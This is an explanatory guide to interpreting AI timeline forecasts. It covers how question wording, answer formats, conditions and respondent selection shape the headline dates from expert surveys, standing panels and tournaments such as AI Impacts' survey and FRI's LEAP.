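# How to read disagreement and selection effects in AI forecasting panels and expert surveys

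## The panels, surveys and tournaments that forecast AI progress

AI forecasts are predictions, usually with a date or a probability attached, about what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what effects it will have. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. There are no past cases from which to estimate when AGI will arrive, so researchers ask people for their predictions. They ask in several ways and get very different dates. Among the groups that answered in 2026, one expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, while another's middle estimate for AGI is 2050.

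Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that estimates have moved earlier in expert surveys, in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. They also call the field immature, partly because it has few forecasts that have come due and could serve to check the forecasters. (Language models drafted most of their overview, which the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published; human researchers directed and checked the text.)

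### Ways of collecting forecasts

In a one-off survey, the organisers ask many people for one set of answers each. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest round had 1,580, as the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* indicates. All respondents had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026).

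The survey has two main milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when every occupation could be fully automated. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), so the two forecast dates came from different people on the same mailing list.

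A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that compare the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists with those of the general public. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI records who gave each answer, so it can track how a person's answers change between survey rounds, which it calls waves. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

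Tournaments add rewards and debate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast better. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on near-term questions goes together with particular views on distant ones. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the XPT's dates for advanced AI are now of mostly historical interest. But 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and *Assessing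 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

Unlike the others, the AI Futures Project is a small team that publishes its own forecasts together with the reasoning. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a period-by-period scenario of rapid AI development. In November 2026 the team published new dates for the arrival of what it calls a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

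To reach its forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended several trends. One was the "research taste" of AI systems, meaning their skill at judging which research is worth doing. A straight line through its recent growth reaches the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on how the team treats uncertainty in the inputs. Another was the speed-up that people who work with AI report in their own labour, which gives mid-2028. The team also ran its own larger model and kept only the simulated histories that match a recent estimate of how much AI is already accelerating AI progress, made by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. That gave a middle date of February 2027. The team members then each made an overall judgment. Readers can follow this argument and dispute any step, but the final number rests on the judgment of a handful of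 people, who say that they published quickly and that the modelling may contain errors.

Open forecasting platforms and Delphi studies are also common. On open platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can register, enter a forecast and change it later, and the site combines the entries into a running estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus has shrunk from 50 years to five, counted from 2025. In a Delphi study, the organisers question the same group over several rounds and show members how the others answered so that they can reconsider. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, rather than naming arrival dates, over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business continues as usual.

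### Basic concepts

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a statement will turn out to be true. For example, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A single forecast like this can hardly be right or wrong by itself, since events with a 20% chance do happen. Testing a forecaster requires many forecasts, and about four in five of the statements given 80% should come true.

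The median is the middle value in a sorted list, and the quartiles mark off the lowest and highest quarters. Suppose five forecasters name the years 2030, 2033, 2040, 2055 and 2100. The median is 2040, and the quartiles are 2033 and 2055. The average is about 2052 because the one very late answer pulls it up. If that answer were 2300 instead, the average would rise by another 40 years, but the median would stay the same.

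A single person's forecast also has a median, the year by which that person thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. That year can differ from the one the person thinks most likely. If someone sees a cluster of probability around 2027 and a long tail of later years, the most likely year comes before the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that 2027 was their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later.

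The sampling frame is the list of people from whom a survey or panel draws its participants. For AI Impacts' latest survey, the list consisted of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five large conferences or in one journal. It left out researchers at AI companies that had stopped publishing in those venues, so AI Impacts could not have learned their opinions, however carefully it sent its invitations.

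A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes final and the forecasts can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists what accuracy the best AI system would reach in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast was 14%. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the question will therefore resolve at 33% or more. Forecasts about AGI in 2050 can't be checked this way for decades.

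For questions with a yes-or-no outcome the most common score is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score over many questions is the average. Because the error is squared, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she states 70%, but 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if she states 90%.

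Superforecasters earned their name by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within months, typically geopolitical ones such as whether two governments will sign a treaty before the end of the year. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI's introduction to the XPT, credits them with a record of accuracy over short time horizons. That skill may not carry over to questions about AI in the 2040s.

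People selected for their past scores also tend to score closer to the average the next time, because a score reflects both skill and luck. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose the average Brier score in a tournament is 0.25, the best group scored 0.15, and luck accounts for half of the differences between people. On a new set of equally hard questions, that group should average about 0.20. Its lead would halve even though nobody in it had become a worse forecaster. The same caution applies to a commentator who becomes famous because one bold prediction came true.

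### The latest headline dates

Two smaller polls supplement the running examples. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, answered a questionnaire before the event. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* summarises the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. In the most recent poll of researchers, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026 who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, gives the results: 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The first two groups make up 46.6% of all 103 respondents, so the median respondent expected AGI in three to five years. This estimate deserves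 less weight than the others because the sample is small and the source is trade press.

| Who answered | Fieldwork | Milestone | Headline date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts' fourth survey | December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Published AI researchers, same survey | December 2024 | FAOL: every occupation could be fully automated | 2098 | Portfolio |
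| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |
| LEAP experts, Wave 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, on condition that this happens before 2100 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, Wave 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Same milestone and condition | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
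| Researchers in the Cybernews poll | 1 to 9 October 2026 | AI equal to a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks | In three to five years (middle answer) | Playtech |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, on condition that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

The two LEAP dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. If an expert gives that an 80% chance, and gives 2050 as the median year if it does, her overall probability of arrival by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. LEAP's next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks from AI instead (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

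The AI Futures team's row and the LEAP experts' row are 23 years apart, but they also differ in the question, the people, the method and when the forecast was made. Each of these can move a headline date by years without any two people disagreeing about AI, so the gap doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree. The wording of the question can move the date most. In AI Impacts' own survey, which used one mailing list and one month of fieldwork, the date for FAOL is 56 years later than the date for HLMI, more than twice the 23-year gap.

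The LEAP experts also answered about six months before the AI Futures team, which names METR's report as the largest single influence on its new dates. Less than three months before that update, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher by the start of 2029. If one report can move a specialist's forecast that far, the gap between a May forecast and a November forecast may partly reflect news that the first group had not yet seen. The groups' members differ too. The summit's organisers warn that its attendees are a self-selected group who work on existential risk. The LEAP dates summarise many panelists' answers, whereas the AI Futures dates come from a few colleagues who share a model.

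These differences can also cancel out and make two groups look closer than they are, so the real disagreement may be larger than the raw gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) questioned people from the US national-security world, ranging from former under secretaries to retired senior officers, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, while the summit attendees' was 2033. Unless both groups understood "AGI" the same way, the closeness of these dates is no more evidence of agreement than the 23-year gap is of disagreement.

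A cleaner comparison uses forecasts made on the same question at the same time. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the AI Futures update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures team called a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely. Mowshowitz, considering the same milestone and the same METR report, put the chance not far below 50%. Their disagreement is modest compared with what the table suggests. But larger disagreements also exist, and Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

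## Checking what the forecasters were asked

Two forecasts can conflict only if they answer the same question, so the first thing to check is the wording the forecasters saw. Seemingly minor changes in wording have moved answers by decades and, in one experiment, by a factor of 750,000. The wording is often available. AI Impacts publishes its definitions and an anonymised dataset of the answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* includes the survey questions in an appendix.

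### Tasks and occupations

The best-known example is the gap between AI Impacts' two milestones, HLMI and FAOL. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording that participants saw in 2023. HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish every task", and FAOL that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task". Both require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both also came with instructions to leave aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

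On a literal reading, FAOL shouldn't come later than HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. But in all four rounds of the survey, respondents put FAOL decades later. The table below shows when the combined forecast reaches 50%. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
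|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, one group of 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive and another group of 774 estimated when FAOL would, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Because AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, the two groups should hold much the same opinions on average, and the gap has to come mainly from the questions.

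Grace and colleagues say they do not know what in the questions causes the difference in answers, and Portfolio reports the same of the researchers who ran the 2024 round. It may be a pure framing effect, meaning that people give different answers to two descriptions of the same event. Or respondents may not regard the two as the same event. Someone might think that a surgeon's job is more than the separate tasks a surgeon performs, so machines could master all the tasks and still not be able to replace the surgeon.

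Besides the change from "task" to "occupation", the two blocks of questions differed in what they told participants to assume. Participants who dated HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", while those who dated FAOL got no such instruction. This could account for some of the gap, but it could account for all of it only if respondents thought such a disruption was quite likely. Suppose they put 80% on HLMI by 2116 if nothing disrupts science. For the instruction alone to explain why the FAOL forecast reaches only 50% by then, they would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents it, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

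The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before dating FAOL, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. So when they reached FAOL, they had already thought about an occupation that would be hard to automate, and FAOL can't come before the date they gave for it. Participants in the HLMI group did no such exercise and may have pictured a typical task when they read "every task". Testing this would require asking the HLMI question after the same occupation questions, or the FAOL question without them.

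An indirect estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI answers. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The method ignores any acceleration and covers only individual research areas, so it can't show that the HLMI date is the better forecast. But it suggests that the researchers' view of progress in their own field fits badly with a wait of 93 years.

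Later accounts tend to omit these details. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* and in the discussion below it, attributes the 69-year gap mainly to a change of one word, from "tasks" to "occupations". That is too simple, because it ignores the missing instruction and the warm-up questions. Sarma and colleagues also cite the gap, but they define HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is far less demanding than what AI Impacts asked about. A reader who knew only this definition would take the gap for an ordinary difference between an easy milestone and a hard one, and would not realize that it was puzzling.

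### Comparing definitions across surveys

Between surveys by different organisers the definitions vary more. The table sets out three milestones from the previous section's list of headline dates.

| Milestone | Work covered | Human standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| AGI (LEAP, Wave 8) | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance | At most five times the cost of human labour |
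| AGI (Cybernews poll) | A wide range of intellectual tasks, including some for which the system had no training | A well-trained person | None in Playtech's account |

The Cybernews poll used the loosest definition of AGI and got the most striking answer. More than a fifth of the researchers it surveyed said that AGI already exists. A person could hold that view and still expect LEAP's version of AGI to be decades away, because a system can do a "wide range" of tasks while failing at many others, whereas LEAP's "every mainly non-physical occupation" allows almost no failures.

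AI Impacts' researchers and the LEAP experts gave dates of 2042 and 2050, but they probably disagree more than those dates suggest because their milestones were defined differently. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and lets machines cost several times as much as people. In those respects it is easier than HLMI and should come sooner, yet the LEAP experts put it later. LEAP also sets a higher human standard, which makes its milestone harder, though nobody has measured by how much.

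A single publication can contain two definitions. The body of the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 8 summary sets the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's standard is much harder to meet, so anyone quoting the 2050 date should say which definition they are using.

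### Years, percentages and odds

Two groups that read the same definition can still give different dates if they have to express their answers in different formats. AI Impacts deliberately varies the format. In its fixed-probabilities format, participants name the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In its fixed-years format, they state the chance that the milestone will arrive within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each participant sees only one format.

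In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecasts for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years format. The published date, 2047, combines the two. If AI Impacts had used only one format, the published date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, with no change in the researchers' views.

It is unclear why asking about fixed years produces later dates. The periods offered may influence people's sense of the timescale, or people may hesitate to give a high probability to anything within ten years. The format also leaves the analyst to estimate when a participant would reach 50%. Suppose a participant gives 20% for 10 years, 40% for 20 years and 70% for 50 years. A straight line between the last two answers reaches 50% at 30 years, but another curve would give another year. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution,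 a flexible curve that can have a long tail of late dates, to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment.

Asking directly for a year can also produce imprecise answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 for full automation of labor (FAOL) were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Such round numbers look like rough guesses at how long it will take, so small differences between them deserve little attention.

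Question format distorts comparisons over time less, as long as the organisers keep the same mix of formats. In 2022, the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years away. A year later, even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years, so the format did not cause the researchers' move towards earlier dates.

LEAP's Wave 8 allows a similar check on a much nearer milestone. METR estimates how long a software task, measured in the working time of a human expert, AI can complete with a given rate of success. For an 80% success rate the figure was 1.5 hours when the wave opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists about this measure in two ways:

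| Group | Longest tasks by the end of 2026 (median) | Year in which eight-hour tasks become possible (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups differ by half an hour when asked for a length but by nine years when asked for a year. The two sets of answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, and at that pace the experts' forecast would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The same calculation gives autumn 2027 for the superforecasters and the very end of that year for the public. Panelists may expect progress to slow, and the public may expect it to slow a great deal. Or naming a distant year may lead people to rely on a general sense of how fast technology moves, which the near-term question does not. Reporters could describe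 the groups as agreeing or as widely split, depending on which question they cited.

The largest effects occur with very small probabilities. Bouchard describes an experiment that FRI published in 2023 on the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. People who answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

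Bouchard does not say whether the respondents were experts or members of the public, so we can't assume the result applies to AI researchers, who may be more used to small numbers. The experiment also changed both the form of the answer and the list of comparison events. But it is easy to see how a percentage scale could inflate estimates of tiny risks. Someone who thinks a risk is roughly 1 in 10,000 would have to write 0.01%. If she writes 1% instead, she multiplies her estimate by a hundred while moving less than one point along the scale. An error of similar size near the middle of the scale, from 50% to 51%, would hardly matter.

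Connacher Murphy, who worked on the LEAP report and replied to Bouchard in a personal capacity, sees this as a problem of measuring low probabilities, separate from how a question is phrased. The distinction is fair, and it means that a median of 5% for extinction is more sensitive to the answer format than an 80% chance of AGI this century.

Wording does not always matter so much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four different questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in 2023. Three had medians of 5% and one had a median of 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance still ranged from 38% to 51% across the questions. But all the questions took free-form numerical answers, so the similar results can't rule out an effect like the one in FRI's experiment.

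When two surveys differ in several ways, you can't tell how much each difference affected the answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the likely reasons. The audience had chosen to attend, was a different kind of group, answered in bands, read an added parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", and answered more than two years later. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the comparison can't show how much.

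### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many forecasts depend on a condition that the headline leaves out. LEAP's date of 2050, for example, assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches a probability of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

To get an ordinary forecast, multiply:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

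Besides the 40% by 2050 given earlier, this yields 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The year that corresponds to an even chance lies between 2050 and 2065. Since 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, it is the year by which the conditional forecast has reached 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, and a straight line puts it halfway between the two dates:

2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 2057.5

So the experts' unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the published date. This estimate assumes that every year from 2050 to 2065 is equally likely. If the earlier years are somewhat more likely, as the shorter distance from 2039 to 2050 suggests, the median is a little earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but FRI's summary includes only their median year, 2047, and no quartiles, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

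The result is approximate for another reason. The 80% and the 2050 are medians over many people, and the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. Take three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 30%. To avoid this error, FRI would have to convert each panelist's answers before taking the median. For readers who have only the summary, 2057 is a rough correction, but it is good enough to show that the condition matters.

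LEAP's condition is unusually convenient because failing it settles the matter: if the panel never agrees before 2100, it has not agreed by 2050 either. Other conditions leave something over. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, and its milestone might still arrive in 2027 despite a slowdown. The full formula then needs another term:

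P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival, if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival, if slowdown)

A hypothetical forecaster might see a 25% chance of a slowdown, and give the milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one. Her overall chance is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 47.5%. She could truthfully call the milestone more likely than not if asked to assume no slowdown, and less likely than not if asked the plain question. Someone who answers 47.5% to the plain question may agree with her completely.

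### Forecasts about what a panel will say

LEAP's AGI question is conditional, and strictly speaking, panelists are also forecasting a future opinion of the panel. FRI uses this method so that a question about a vague concept can resolve. In LEAP's first wave, the method led to a public dispute and a correction.

The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. FRI asked its panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. FRI's report and its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum presented this as a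 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

Bouchard objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted again. The share will be close to 0 or 100%, so any answer in between seems odd.

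The oddness depends on how FRI scores the answers. FRI scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. If the future panel is certain to be right and unanimous, someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51%, since 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%. Her best forecast of the vote share then equals her probability, and FRI's original presentation would have been correct. If she expected to be scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be the median outcome, 100%.

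A real panel may be divided or mistaken. The blogger titotal, whom Bouchard credits with a large part in the eventual correction, separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Imagine a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability, and that if it doesn't, the panel will wrongly choose "rapid" with 20% probability. Her answer to the question about the most common choice should be

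0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.361

or 36%, well above the 23% that she gives to rapid progress itself. The excess doesn't require a panel biased towards "rapid". With a 10% chance of error in either direction the result is 28%.

For the question that FRI did ask, titotal supposed a panel of 57 and a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, 49 members will say so, and if it isn't, 13 will say so anyway. The average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 members, or 37% of the panel. The median is 13 members, or 23%, because that outcome has a 77% chance. (titotal's own totals, 20 and 11, differ slightly.) A forecaster who knows the scoring rule should therefore answer with the average, 37%, and one who assumes the other rule should answer with the median, 23%, even if they have the same beliefs about AI and the panel.

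The published 23% is consistent with several different beliefs about rapid progress. Suppose the average expert understood the question perfectly and expected 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. A predicted share of 23% then implies that she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance, because 0.043 × 0.9 + 0.957 × 0.2 = 0.23. If she expected 10% of the panel to answer wrongly in either case, it implies about 16%. If she ignored the panel and gave her own view, it means 23%. These calculations leave out the moderate scenario, which would complicate them further.

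Probably few panelists did any of this arithmetic. The scenarios and instructions run to about three and a half pages. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said in the discussion that he had mistakenly thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He took his mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. He did not give up on expert surveys in general, but he thought organisers should test several framings more often. FRI had already excluded another first-wave question, on students' use of AI, from its analysis because too many people misunderstood it.

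FRI asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came to pass. A question about progress itself would then have no agreed outcome to score, but a vote would still provide one. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, added that an organiser may trust the panel more than any one member. For example, a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happens. If FRI asks him what his peers will say, it can reward him for predicting their answers accurately, whatever his own opinion is.

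The point about scoring is sound, but the answer still doesn't measure belief about AI. As titotal replied, one person may say 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, while another may say 50% because he expects the panel to answer more or less at random. A better design would also ask forecasters for the probability of rapid progress itself. FRI could then score the prediction about the panel and report the belief about AI, and comparing the two would show how far each forecaster trusts the panel.

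By 2 December 2025 FRI had changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that progress best matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem had no large effect on the report's results, which rested on five main findings with several pieces of evidence each. titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest. But the correction leaves readers without an estimate of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

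Wave 8's AGI question asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so panelists no longer have to turn a probability into a vote share. But an expert might still answer 80% either because she doubts that AGI will arrive this century or because she doubts that the panel would acknowledge its arrival.

### The range of options on offer

Bouchard's first objection to the scenario question was about the slow scenario, and the correction did not resolve it. In that scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write respectable short stories and arrange a family holiday, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard considers this close to AGI already. Panelists could not choose a slower scenario or "none", so they may have treated this one as the least progress that could happen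 and shifted all their answers towards faster progress, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Murphy replied that "best matching" covers the missing option, since a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still match it best. He accepted that FRI should have kept those words when it reported the results. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI that year, argued that the answers are evidence against a strong effect, because the experts gave the slow scenario only 28% and so most of them did not seem to find it an absurdly high floor.

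Tereick's argument is weaker than it looks, because a low figure would be expected with or without anchoring. Anchoring would make the slow scenario seem like a natural floor. Bouchard noted that FRI's defenders could have cited a high figure as reassurance just as easily, by saying that panelists had seen through the framing. Measuring the effect would require putting a second version of the question to a comparable group. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one of near stagnation.

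Whether the slow scenario was too ambitious for 2030 is a separate question, and the evidence on software has since moved against Bouchard. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and a model can handle longer tasks at a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and the result has no bearing on household robots, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect until 2032. Murphy mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. They had read the same description that Bouchard took for near-AGI, yet their answers would look the same as those of someone who shared Bouchard's reading.

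### A checklist for the question

- Find the question in the organisers' own document, and don't rely on a later summary for the definition.
- Note which tasks count, how good the machine must be, what it may cost, and whether it must be in use or merely feasible.
- See whether people gave a year, a percentage or odds. Be most careful with risks of a few per cent or less.
- Look for every "if". Where the organisers also asked how likely the condition is, convert the forecast. Where they did not, quote it with the condition attached.
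- Check whether the forecast concerns AI or a future vote about AI.
- Look for another version of the question, put to similar people. If there isn't one, the effect of the wording is unknown, which is different from small.

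## Checking who was invited and who answered

Surveys with identical wording can get different results because different people answered them. A person's opinion counts in a survey of AI researchers only if she went into AI research, the organisers had her on their list, and she replied. Her opinion about AI can influence all three, so the respondents may not think like the people a reader has in mind.

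An early survey shows how these influences can add up. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists the groups they questioned, which included the 100 most cited authors in AI, the members of the Greek AI association and the participants of three conferences, two of them about AGI. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates and, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, were also the most likely to reply. Of the 170 people who answered, only 29 came from the list of most cited authors, while 72 (42%) had attended an AGI conference, although AGI was a small specialism at the time.

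### Who goes into AI research

People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to work on it than people who expect decades of little progress. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* therefore argues that AI researchers' forecast dates are probably too early. ("Optimistic" here means expecting rapid progress, whether or not its consequences are good.) A forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as temperament and a general view of how technology develops. If temperament influences who enters the field, researchers will expect AI sooner than a random group of people would if they knew everything the researchers know. The same selection should happen within the field, since the researchers most optimistic about general intelligence are the most likely to specialise in it.

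To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts used the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. The samples are small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

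AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits, because wishful thinking and other causes probably account for part of them. It also attributes most of the bias to the smaller group in each comparison. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI researchers specialise in AGI and name 2040 on average, while the other 90 name 2060. If sorting is the only reason for the gap, the date without it is the average of all 100:

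0.1 × 2040 + 0.9 × 2060 = 2058

The AGI researchers are then 18 years too early, and the others only two years too late.

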